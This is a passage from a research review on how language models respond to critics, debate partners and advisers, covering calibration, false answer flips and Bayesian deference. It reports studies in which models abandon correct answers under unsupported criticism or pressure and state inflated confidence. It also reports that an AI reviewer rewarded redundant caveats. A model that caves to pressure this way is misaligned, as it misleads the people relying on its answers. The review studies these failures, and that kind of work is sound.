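Correct minorities also lost more often in larger groups. With three agents, a correct minority lost in 11.4% of runs and preceded a correct final answer in 7.9%. With seven, the figures were 17.7% and 2.5%. Increasing the group from three to seven agents didn't significantly reduce failures, but giving the agents retrieved evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining several facts. Like other critics, a debating partner helps most when it brings information the writer lacks.

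### When both sides expect to win

When a debate has a winner and a loser, researchers can detect overconfidence without knowing which side was right. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates between ten models on policy questions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and privately estimated its chance of winning after writing each one.

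The models put their chances of winning at 72.9% on average after the opening speeches, which they wrote without seeing the other side's case. The average rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. By the end, both sides put their chances above 75% in 61.7% of the debates.

Exactly one side wins each debate, so well-calibrated models would average 50% confidence, regardless of how good the speeches were or who judged them. An average of 83.3% means an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 0.33. The rise in average confidence is also incoherent, because a strong rebuttal should raise one side's chances and lower the other's by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged.

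Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to give themselves more than a 75% chance of winning. That is slightly too strong for a single debate, because each side stated its chances before seeing the other's latest speech, so both could have had some reason for optimism. But this can't usually be true of calibrated debaters, and it can't explain an average so far above 50%.

The models might have assumed that they were better than their opponents. To rule this out, the researchers had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. Average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Telling models to consider why the opponent might win limited the rise, from 67.0% to 70.1%, but the final figure was still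 20 points too high for an even match.

This may be partly because models place extra confidence in their own text, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured in ordinary question answering, and partly because a debater has just spent its turn looking for reasons on one side. Both explanations apply to any writer that answers a critic point by point. But these models were defending assigned positions and estimating their chances of winning, not the truth of a claim, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a model that is free to change its answer.

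### Better use of confidence within a debate

Ji's panel provides some evidence that confidence can become more informative during a debate. The three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judged each claim independently, then read each other's arguments and judged it again. The AUROC of their confidence rose from 0.535, barely better than chance, to 0.606, which is still only slightly informative.

The gain is small, and Ji gives no margin of error for it. It also can't be attributed to the debate, because there was no comparison group that judged the claims twice without debating. The scores remained poorly calibrated after the second round. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for verdicts with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7. The second-round arguments mostly repeated points from the first, as one would expect from copies that all had the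 same evidence.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence of others. They start from a mathematical model that explains why ordinary debate among copies may achieve nothing on average. Each copy's belief is a tally, with r points for the right answer out of s in total, and its chance of answering correctly is p = r ÷ s. It then hears N answers from identical copies and adds one point for each. On average, N × p of these answers are right, so the expected new chance is

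(r + N × p) ÷ (s + N) = p

Suppose a copy has six points out of ten for the right answer, which gives it a 60% chance of answering correctly, and it then receives five answers that each add a point. If four are right, its chance rises to 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. If only two are right, it falls to 8 ÷ 15, or 53%. Over many debates the average stays at 60%, but each debate pulls the copies toward whichever answer came up more often, so agreement grows without any gain in accuracy. This calculation only counts answers, and leaves out the possibility that a copy recognises a better argument.

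If more confident answers are more often right, the copies can break this deadlock by giving those answers more weight, which raises the expected chance of a right answer. Ordinary models' confidence may be too weakly related to correctness for this to work. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, the correlation between a copy's first confidence score and whether its answer was right was only 0.02 to 0.17.

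Zhu and colleagues therefore trained models with rewards for correct answers and accurate confidence. The confidence reward was proportional to log(confidence) when the answer was correct and log(1 − confidence) when it was wrong, so a model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being correct. Five copies then debated for five rounds, each giving its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10.

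The trained copies were more accurate than ordinary debaters on every test. With Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, ordinary debate scored 72.7%, a vote on the first answers 76.4%, and the trained copies 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ordinary debate scored 31.6%, the vote 29.0%, and the trained copies 35.2%.

Training alone could have produced these gains, so the researchers also trained copies to pick the best answer without exchanging confidence. They then gave both kinds of team a deliberately varied set of first answers. The teams that used confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, mostly by two percentage points or less. The main results are about accuracy, so they show that calibrated confidence can improve a debate, but they do not show whether confidence stays calibrated throughout.

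### Debaters and listeners

A debate can also inform an outside judge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, citing sources. In another 448, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a side chosen at random. Participants could ask questions, and they stated their answer and confidence before and after.

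Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among people who heard a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% among those who heard one adviser. The Brier scores of their final judgments were 0.231 and 0.335, respectively. Accuracy explains only part of this difference. If everyone had always stated a confidence equal to their group's accuracy, the debate group would have scored 0.21 and the one-adviser group 0.24. Both groups were overconfident, but the debate group was less so and came much closer to that score.

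The single adviser was a weak baseline for debate because it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The study's figures imply that people were right in about 84% of sessions with a correct adviser and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. If those rates stayed the same, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead to more accurate judgments than a debate.

These results don't contradict Prasad and Nguyen's, because a debater's confidence and a listener's confidence are different outcomes. Debaters have written one side of the case and estimate how well they are doing, while listeners have heard both sides and estimate whether a claim is true. Listeners can learn from the arguments even if each debater is far too confident. A strong objection can make a listener less certain while the debater who has just answered it becomes more certain.

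In a critique-and-revise loop, the model that defends and rewrites its own draft is in the same position as a debater. A developer who needs a confidence score could instead ask a separate model that has read the draft, the criticism and the reply. That model would also need testing. GPT-4o was about as accurate as people when it judged the COVID-19 debates (69.8% against 70.1%), but the AI judges in Prasad and Nguyen's policy debates disagreed with one another and sometimes reached different verdicts on the same debate.

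## Critics that are wrong

A single critic can lead a writer to change a right answer to a wrong one, even without group pressure. How often this happens depends on how often the critic objects to right answers and how often the writer gives in. The effect on calibration also depends on how confident the writer is afterwards, which few studies have measured.

### Corrections and false flips

Revision can correct wrong answers, but it can also make right answers wrong. Comparing accuracy before and after revision shows only the difference between the number of corrections and the number of new errors.

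Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to handle criticism. They counted all four outcomes on multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. After each first answer, the model received a stock comment that challenged the answer, asked for a check or expressed support. The comments contained no information about the question. These are the smaller model's results in chemistry:

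| Share of all questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stayed right | 52.0% | 44.5% |
| Right, became wrong (false flip) | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Wrong, became right (correction) | 1.0% | 16.5% |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 45.5% | 33.0% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 53.5% | 50.5% |
| Accuracy after criticism | 53.0% | 61.0% |

After training, revision raised accuracy by 10.5 percentage points, but the model changed 12% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 3% before training. Judging by the percentages, the test had 200 questions, and the number of these false flips rose from 3 to 12. False flips became more common in all six combinations of model and subject. In biology, the smaller model changed 29% of its correct answers to wrong ones, even though criticism raised its accuracy from 24.4% to 35.5%.

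Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a different reward for each outcome: 1 point for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for leaving a wrong one wrong, and −1 for changing a right one to a wrong one. The difference between the two outcomes was therefore 1.6 points when the model's first answer was right and 1.1 when it was wrong, which should make the model less likely to change its answers.

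This reward seems to have worked, judging by the larger model's averages over the three subjects. Before training, the model corrected 2.8% of answers and falsely flipped 2.7%. A reward for the final answer alone raised both figures by about one point, so accuracy hardly changed. The full four-part reward raised corrections to 8.1% and cut false flips to 1.7%. The overall rise in false flips came from an extra step at the end, in which a separately trained model reads the question and the candidate answers and gives the final one. This step raised corrections to 13.5% and false flips to 4.6%. Xu and colleagues describe it as making the output consistent, but it evidently changes answers too.

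### How often the writer gives in

Stock comments don't show what happens when a critic makes a specific mistake. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked every objection in a small experiment with 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of them. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each attempt, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once, using the reviewer's critique.

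| Reviewer | Right answers rejected | Of these, became wrong | Wrong answers rejected | Of these, became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (self-review) | 18 of 52 | 3 | 41 of 48 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 of 52 | 0 | 27 of 48 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 52 | 0 | 2 of 48 | 0 |

Self-review caught the most errors but also rejected a third of the right answers. The writer repeated its answer in 15 of those 18 cases, so the rejections did little damage. The three answers it changed all became wrong. If the writer had changed all 18, accuracy would have fallen to 43% instead of rising to 58%. The rate of false flips can therefore be low even when the critic is bad.

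Tanveer's reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have caused some of the mistaken rejections. Also, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, so it was somewhat less careful than its single mistaken rejection suggests.

Writers accept wrong critiques far more often when the critic argues for a particular wrong answer. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a critic a false answer key and had it write critiques to match. When GPT-5 was shown these critiques, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 0.4% on technical medical statements and from 81.6% to 26.0% on puzzles that involve putting items in order. GPT-5 may have been unable to check the medical statements from memory, but it could have worked out the puzzles, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why it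 accepted the critiques.

Hassell and colleagues noticed that critics sometimes kept arguing for a wrong answer after seeing the correct one. They therefore made the critic restate the correct answer and judge the response against it before explaining anything, and they report that this greatly reduced the problem. A developer who gives a critic a reliable source should still check that the critique agrees with it.

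### Telling a model that it was wrong

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, separated the content of a critique from the statement that an answer is wrong. They used questions about cause and effect that a model gets wrong if it mistakes correlation for causation. GPT-4o wrote critiques of the reasoning without being given the right answers. In some conditions, the feedback also included the cue "you previously evaluated incorrectly", whether or not that was true.

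| Feedback | GPT-4 Turbo, wrong answers corrected | GPT-4 Turbo, right answers lost | GPT-5.2, right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Cue only | 81.8% | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| Causal critique only | 55.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Causal critique and cue | 84.7% | 10.2% | 27.1% |

The cue led GPT-4 Turbo to correct more of its errors but also to abandon right answers. Because 87.5% of its first answers were right, switching even a modest share of them to wrong answers outweighs many corrections. At these rates, if every answer received the same feedback, final accuracy would be about 94% with the critique alone, 89% with the critique and the cue, and 71% with the cue alone. The questions appear to call for a yes or no, so the cue points the model to the other answer, whether or not that answer is right. With more possible answers, the model would probably correct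 fewer errors in response to the cue.

Each condition included only about 49 right answers, so finding no false flips is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The GPT-5.2 results are also hard to interpret, because the model got about 99% of the 1,360 questions wrong in this run, up from 3.7% two months earlier. That would leave only about ten right answers, so it is unclear where the 49 came from. In a separate test with just 20 right answers for each of six models, "Are you sure?" flipped 20% of GPT-5.2's right answers, compared with none here, which shows that samples this small are weak evidence.

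Even a polite question can lead a model to abandon a right answer. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked models "Are you sure?" after each answer to 3,270 yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o abandoned 11% of its right answers and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 59%. The researchers also traced how strongly Llama 3 8B favoured the right answer at each layer of the network, and found almost the same pattern after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong."

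### Knowing that an answer is wrong

Except on yes-or-no questions, a model can learn that its answer is wrong without learning the right one. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured error detection and error correction separately on 500 school mathematics problems. Each model judged whether its own wrong solutions were correct, tried to correct them, and tried again with a hint about where the first mistake was.

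| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 |

GPT-3.5 recognised most of its errors but corrected about a quarter of them. Claude corrected almost three times as many as it recognised, presumably because solving a problem again can lead to the right answer without the model spotting the mistake. Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that labelled every solution wrong would get a perfect recognition score. The results also don't show how many right answers the same prompts would have changed to wrong ones.

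Li says in the abstract that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected slightly more errors with them. A sample of 30 errors is too small to show that this was a real benefit. The hints were each model's own guesses about which step was wrong, and a wrong guess directs the model to a correct step. The results for GPT-3.5 and Claude may therefore show the harm of bad hints, not of hints in general.

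Accurate hints help only a little. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini corrected 16.9% of wrong solutions within three attempts. Marking the suspect passages raised this to 19.9%, and marking the true errors would have raised it to only about 20.3%.

The writer usually fails to fix an error because it lacks the right answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports on 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong when asked a second time. Asking again through a fifth turn fixed two, and starting a new chat fixed none. Adding a retrieved sentence helped only to the extent that the sentence contained the answer. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) found the same limit with properties of materials. An additional detector raised the share of wrong formation energies caught from 19% to about 95%, but it didn't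 supply correct values. When the model regenerated the flagged values, only 46% were right, and overall accuracy didn't improve.

The best-calibrated response to a justified objection may therefore be to lower confidence in the answer without replacing it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that when models flagged a wrong answer, their replacement was also wrong more than half the time in every group with enough cases to judge. A replacement stated as firmly as the original would usually be overconfident. Models can also abstain too readily. When Qwen2.5-7B had the option to abstain, it did so on 94% of the questions it had kept getting wrong but also on 62% of those it had kept getting right.

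### A critic that praised the best option

A critic can also misdirect a search even when its comments sound sensible. In *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B searched for the best way to build a classifier, a program that sorts records into two groups. In each of eight rounds, the model received the scores so far, generated comments on them and chose one of 96 set-ups to try next.

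In one run, the first choice was a method called LightGBM, which scored an AUROC of 0.930. In every later round, Llama repeated that LightGBM had performed strongly, yet it never found anything better. Its last three choices scored 0.902, 0.880 and 0.651. The system kept the best result found so far:

best after round t = max(best after round t − 1, score in round t)

The run therefore ended with 0.930, whereas a system that accepted the latest version would have ended with 0.651. But the rule protects only what the search has already found. In the main experiment, which used the same data but a different prompt, the critic steered the search away from good set-ups altogether, and the average final score was 0.245 lower than with random choices. Random search also beat the critic on six of the other seven datasets, typically by about 0.03.

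Keeping the best result makes random mistakes almost harmless, because a bad choice wastes one round and leaves the best score unchanged. When Du and colleagues replaced every choice of a near-ideal critic with a random one, the final score fell by at most 0.005. Always choosing the worst option cost up to 0.093. They summarise the difference in a simplified model. With probability q, the critic's advice makes a round worth m random choices, and with probability β it wastes the round. Over T rounds, the search is then worth

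effective random choices = T × (1 + q × (m − 1) − β)

The critic can beat random search only if q × (m − 1) is greater than β, where q is the share of rounds that are each worth m random choices and β is the share that are wasted. For example, if one round in five is worth three random choices, half the rounds are wasted, and the rest are worth one random choice each, eight rounds are worth only 7.2 random choices.

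Much of the harm came from a weak model and a short search. In a longer search, with 250 set-ups and 20 rounds, the harm almost disappeared on the three datasets retested. Models of 14 billion parameters or more never lost more than about 0.03. A single model call produced both the comment and the next choice, so the experiment can't show which caused the harm.

A writing loop can use the same safeguard only if it has a reliable score. Tests can provide one for a program, but an AI reviewer may just give higher scores for redundant caveats, as in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*.

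### Confidence after a mistaken correction

Xu and colleagues, Tanveer, Hassell and colleagues, Chang and Geng, and Li reported whether answers changed, but not how confident the models were after a false flip, so their results can't show that models are more confident in the mistakes a critic introduces. The studies that did measure confidence after misleading input disagree on whether it rose or fell.

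Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini which of two responses was better, then argued for the other one. The models reversed 49% of their decisions. Their stated confidence usually fell slightly after a reversal but remained far too high, given that 64% of the reversals were harmful.

Confidence also fell when a user complained about working code. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), five models checked whether their code met each requirement and then received a complaint with no failing test to support it. The models' confidence dropped by roughly the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement. The strongest models lost more confidence when the code was right than when it was wrong.

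A wrong answer can instead raise a model's confidence if the model sees it before committing to one of its own. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) reports that, in this case, confidence rose by 23.6 points to 69.2 out of 100, while accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 34.0%. In a related test, agents with limited means of checking recorded an answer before seeing the wrong one. They kept 65 of 68 right answers, but changed 64 of 141 wrong answers to the wrong answer supplied. These changes don't affect accuracy, so a count of false flips misses them, even though the critic's error has entered the text. Confidence also rose after many switches in the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied.

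The choice of measure can also reverse the result. In *Not One Belief*, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, while the length-adjusted probability of its answers often rose on the same turns. After one user message, expected calibration error (ECE) fell when calculated from stated confidence, rose when calculated from answer probability, and stayed the same when calculated from the probability the model assigned to its answer being true.

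The wording of a changed answer may give readers little warning that the original was right. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models abandoned right answers after reading misleading assertions. When the assertions had no named source, 95% of the explanations for these changes gave new reasons about the subject itself, and only 1.4% mentioned reconsidering. Confidence in the first answer also only weakly predicted which right answers a model would abandon, with a median AUROC of about 0.62.

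A record of what a model has already established can help keep it from abandoning correct positions. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, unsupported complaints made the models reverse their position on 12.2% of the requirements their code already met. When the models saw a checklist of their earlier claims and a rule for when to revise, they reversed only 1 of 6,130. Neither the checklist nor the rule worked alone. A model that ignored every complaint would score just as well, so a low reversal rate is useful only if the model still accepts correct complaints.

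## When a model should defer to a critic

How much a model should revise its confidence when a critic objects depends on how often the model is right, how often the critic is right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, combines these factors.

### An adviser who disagrees

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A model is 80% sure of one, and an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. Since they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The model's answer is therefore right with a probability of

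0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63

The model should keep its answer and lower its confidence from 80% to about 63%. If the adviser had agreed, confidence should have risen to 0.56 ÷ 0.62, or 90%. For a model with confidence c and an adviser with accuracy r, the general formula is

confidence after contradiction = c(1 − r) ÷ (c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r)

This falls below one half only when r is greater than c, so with two options the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's own confidence. If the adviser is right half the time, the model should change neither its answer nor its confidence.

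A contradiction counts for more when there are more options, because a mistaken adviser is less likely to pick any particular answer. If there are four options, and the model's doubt and the adviser's errors are spread evenly over the alternatives, the model's confidence in its answer should fall to 57%. The probability that the adviser's answer is right rises from 7% to 33%, so the model should keep its own.

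Errors are rarely spread so evenly. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write the correct shift in log-odds towards the adviser's answer as

shift = log(r ÷ (1 − r)) − log(chance that a mistaken adviser gives this answer)

An answer that most mistaken advisers would give, such as a popular misconception, is weaker evidence than an unusual answer from an equally reliable source.

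### A critic that flags errors

Many critics only report that something is wrong. Let e be the draft's error rate, h the share of errors that the critic flags and f the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. Then

chance of error after a flag = e × h ÷ (e × h + (1 − e) × f)

The table compares two critics that each catch 90% of errors in a draft with an error rate of 20%.

| Correct answers flagged | All answers flagged | Chance of error after a flag | Chance of error without a flag |
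|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 27% | 6% |
| 5% | 22% | 82% | 3% |

A developer who measured only the share of errors caught would rate these critics equally. But if a model rewrote everything the less careful critic flagged, most of the answers it rewrote would already have been correct.

Whether a model should defer to the same critic can also depend on the task. In Tanveer's test on olympiad problems, self-review rejected 41 of 48 wrong answers and 18 of 52 right ones, so 69% of its rejections were justified. If it kept those rates on easier problems, where only 20% of answers were wrong, 38% of its rejections would be justified.

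A model should become more confident in an answer when the critic doesn't flag it, because the missing flag is also evidence. If the model is calibrated, its average confidence across flagged and unflagged answers is the same after the review as before. With the less careful critic, confidence falls to 73% for the 66% of answers that are flagged and rises to 94% for the other 34%, which averages out to the original 80%. If a model's confidence rises after every review, whether or not the critic flags the answer, the model was miscalibrated either before the review or after it.

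A flag doesn't supply a better answer. If p is the chance that the flagged draft is wrong, and x is the chance that a replacement is right when the draft was wrong, replacing the draft pays only when

p × x > 1 − p

Deferring to the more careful critic improves accuracy only if revision corrects more than 22% of wrong drafts. GPT-3.5 corrected about 27% of its wrong solutions in Li's test, which would be just above that threshold. At that rate, the replacement would be right about 22% of the time and the draft 18%, so either answer should be hedged. With the less careful critic, even if revision corrected every wrong draft, the replacement would be right only 27% of the time, against 73% for the draft.

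### Shared mistakes

Both calculations change if the critic tends to fail on the same questions as the model. In the two-option example, the two would both be wrong on 6% of questions if their errors were independent. The table covers higher shares, with the model still right on 80% of questions and the critic on 70%.

| Questions both get wrong | Model's confidence after contradiction | Model's confidence after agreement |
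|---|---|---|
| 6% (independent) | 63% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 86% |
| 15% | 75% | 81% |
| 20% | 100% | 78% |

In the 15% row, the correlation between the model's errors and the adviser's is about 0.49, close to the 0.52 that Ji measured between two copies of GPT-5.5 Chat in different roles. At that level, neither agreement nor disagreement should change the model's confidence much. In the last row, the adviser makes all the model's mistakes and some others, so they disagree only when the adviser is wrong. Once shared errors exceed about 17% of questions, the adviser's disagreement is evidence for the draft.

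Blind spots that a critic shares with the writer do more harm when the critic flags nothing than when it flags an error. Suppose the more careful critic catches only 40% of errors because it shares the writer's misconceptions, but still flags 5% of correct answers. A flagged answer then has a 67% chance of being wrong, so the flag is still a useful warning. But the error rate among unflagged answers rises from 3% to 14%, and a writer that treats the lack of a flag as approval will be too confident.

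### How models weigh advice

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with the Bayesian calculation. The main subject was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. It answered questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees, and got about three quarters right. The researchers measured its confidence using token probabilities calibrated on 40,000 other questions.

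A second request then gave the model advice from another language model and asked for a final answer. The researchers varied three things:

- the model's earlier answer was either visible or replaced by "xx";
- the adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer;
- the adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten.

This gave 36 combinations, each with 2,000 questions. The adviser did not exist, so Kumaran and colleagues could set its answers and accuracy freely. They could also hide the model's earlier answer by leaving it out of the prompt, which would be impossible with people, who remember what they chose. They tracked confidence in the first answer even when the model changed its answer. The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence was above or below the Bayesian figure.

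| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agreeing | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposing | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Seeing its own first answer raised Gemma's confidence by 0.21, although the answer added no information about the city. It also made Gemma less likely to change that answer. When given opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of cases if the first answer was hidden and in 39.2% if it was visible. With no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones.

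When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice moved it 1.1 times as far. When the answer was visible, the ratio for opposing advice was still 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. Advisers with a stated accuracy near 50% can distort these ratios because the correct change is close to zero, so the gap of 0.30 in the table is a safer measure of the overreaction.

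Gemma's readiness to switch also had sharp thresholds. With its first answer hidden, it usually switched if its confidence was below 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for 60% and 0.96 for 70%, and usually kept its answer above those levels. An ideal chooser would also have sharp thresholds, because it always picks the likelier option, but they would be at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. In the worked example, Gemma would usually have dropped the answer it was 80% sure of, when it should have kept it and lowered its confidence to 63%.

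The thresholds come from Gemma 3 12B alone. Kumaran and colleagues ran the main test with fewer questions on other models, and used closer latitudes to make it hard enough for GPT-4o and o1-preview.

| Model | Switched after opposing advice, hidden / visible | Gap from Bayes, no advice, visible | Gap from Bayes, opposing advice, hidden / visible | Size of update relative to Bayes, opposing / agreeing |
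|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% / 39.2% | +0.21 | −0.30 / +0.09 | 2.58 / 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% / 39.2% | +0.14 | −0.34 / +0.01 | 3.40 / 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% / 83.8% | +0.14 | −0.31 / −0.25 | 2.44 / 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% / 36.2% | not available | not available | not available |

Gemma 3 27B looks almost perfectly calibrated when it is shown its answer and opposing advice together, but only because two large errors cancel out. These errors don't cancel out in GPT-4o. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often after advice that agreed with it than after advice that opposed it, and the researchers concluded that the model couldn't follow advice in this format.

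Further tests on Gemma 3 12B narrowed down why it sticks to visible answers. The model wasn't just copying, since it changed 74.5% of visible answers when the researchers had replaced them with obvious errors. The bias persisted with fictional cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, but vanished when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed visible and hidden answers about equally often (33.2% and 31.3%).

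That result complicates the fix that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues proposed for ownership bias, which is to ask the model for its confidence as if the user had written the answer. Relabelling the draft may remove the unearned confidence, but it also removes the ownership label that was limiting the model's overreaction to criticism. A loop that relabels the draft before showing the model a critic's objections could make the model wrongly change its answer more often.

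The Bayesian benchmark assumes that the model believes the stated accuracy and that the adviser's errors are independent of the model's own. Gemma's prompt described the adviser as trained on "exactly the same dataset", which suggests that they share some errors. In that case, an ideal reasoner would have reacted even less to the opposing advice, so the benchmark probably understates Gemma's overreaction.

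### Later evidence on updating

Kawada and Kellis found a similar imbalance with a different method. They measured how probable each candidate answer was for a model before showing it one from a tool or a user. For two candidates, their theory amounts to

new odds = (old odds)^w × strength of the evidence

For a Bayesian reasoner, w is 1. In arithmetic tests on nine open models, it was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their prior beliefs. Even if the model that is 80% sure judged the 70% adviser's evidence correctly, these weights would leave its confidence between 36% and 51%, when it should be 63%.

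The theory also predicts that the loss compounds, because each new message acts on beliefs that the previous one has already changed. After three messages, the original odds are raised to the power w³. If w is 0.4, an initial confidence of 80% then has only as much influence as a confidence of 52% would in a Bayesian calculation. Kawada and Kellis confirmed the predicted order effects for successive messages. In loops with several rounds of criticism, a well-founded first answer may therefore have little influence by the end.

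How good a critic has to be also depends on the writer. If G is the writer's accuracy alone, P₊ its accuracy after seeing a right suggestion and P₋ its accuracy after a wrong one, consulting the critic helps when the share of its suggestions that are right is above

(G − P₋) ÷ (P₊ − P₋)

Suppose a strong writer is right 80% of the time alone, 95% after a right suggestion and 50% after a wrong one. Critique improves its accuracy only if the critic is right more than about 67% of the time. For a weaker writer with figures of 40%, 85% and 20%, the threshold is about 31%. A critic that is right half the time would therefore help the weak writer and harm the strong one.

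Models don't always overreact to contrary evidence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that, in simulated persuasion games with a prosecution and a defence, large models roughly followed Bayes' rule but discounted weak evidence that came after stronger evidence for the other side. The type of evidence may explain why this differs from the findings of Kumaran and colleagues, who gave models a definite opposing answer with a stated accuracy.

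The source's label can also matter. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave four models conflicting advice from a human and another language model. When the prompt called the human an expert, models that changed their answer moved towards the human in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset. That fell to 28% to 40% when the prompt called the human a friend. Preferring experts is reasonable if the label reflects accuracy, but in many loops the "expert reviewer" is the same model with a different instruction.

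Even a model that applied Bayes' rule perfectly would need a sound starting probability. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that the stated confidence of four models without extended reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for calibrated token probabilities. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer or choose "I don't know", as it also was in four reasoning models. A stated confidence of 80% may therefore reflect how ready the model is to defend its answer, so a developer should check stated confidence against known results before using it to decide how much weight to give a critic.

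### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have debated a version of this problem in which neither side has a better record. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018) describes epistemic peers as people with equal knowledge, ability and impartiality who have considered the evidence with equal care. In David Christensen's example, two friends who have been right equally often in the past work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One is confident that each person owes $43, and the other is confident that each owes $45.

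Christensen thinks each friend should now take the other's figure about as seriously as their own. Adam Elga, who defends giving both views equal weight, argues that before the meal the friends would have thought each of them equally likely to be wrong if they disagreed. The disagreement alone gives them no reason to change that judgment. If each could still favour their own answer, then after many disagreements each could conclude that they were the better calculator without ever checking a bill. Bayes' rule gives the same result when two people who are each right 80% of the time pick different answers from two options, since each person's confidence in their own answer falls to 50%.

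Thomas Kelly objects that equal weight ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose one friend added the bill correctly and the other forgot a dish. If both move to the midpoint, the friend who added correctly gets no credit for it. Kelly thinks a person should weigh all their evidence, including both their original reasons and the fact that a peer disagrees. *Change My View?* (2026) also describes Kelly's concern that if both people have seen the same evidence, treating the peer's opinion as further evidence about the bill counts that evidence twice.

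Defenders of equal weight can reply that the peer's opinion is evidence about whether one's own reasoning went wrong. The friend who forgot the dish feels just as sure, so they can't follow the advice "stand firm if you reasoned well." Kelly can answer that a rule may be correct even when people misapply it. In practice, a writing model that can retrace the calculation should give the result more weight than the critic's record, but if it can't check its reasoning, that record is the best guide available.

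The definition of a peer also doesn't require independence. Two copies of one model fit the definition almost perfectly because they have equal knowledge and ability, but the table on shared mistakes shows that one copy's opinion may add little to the other's. Unlike the friends in the restaurant, developers don't have to assume that two models are equal, because they can measure how often each is right and how often both fail together.

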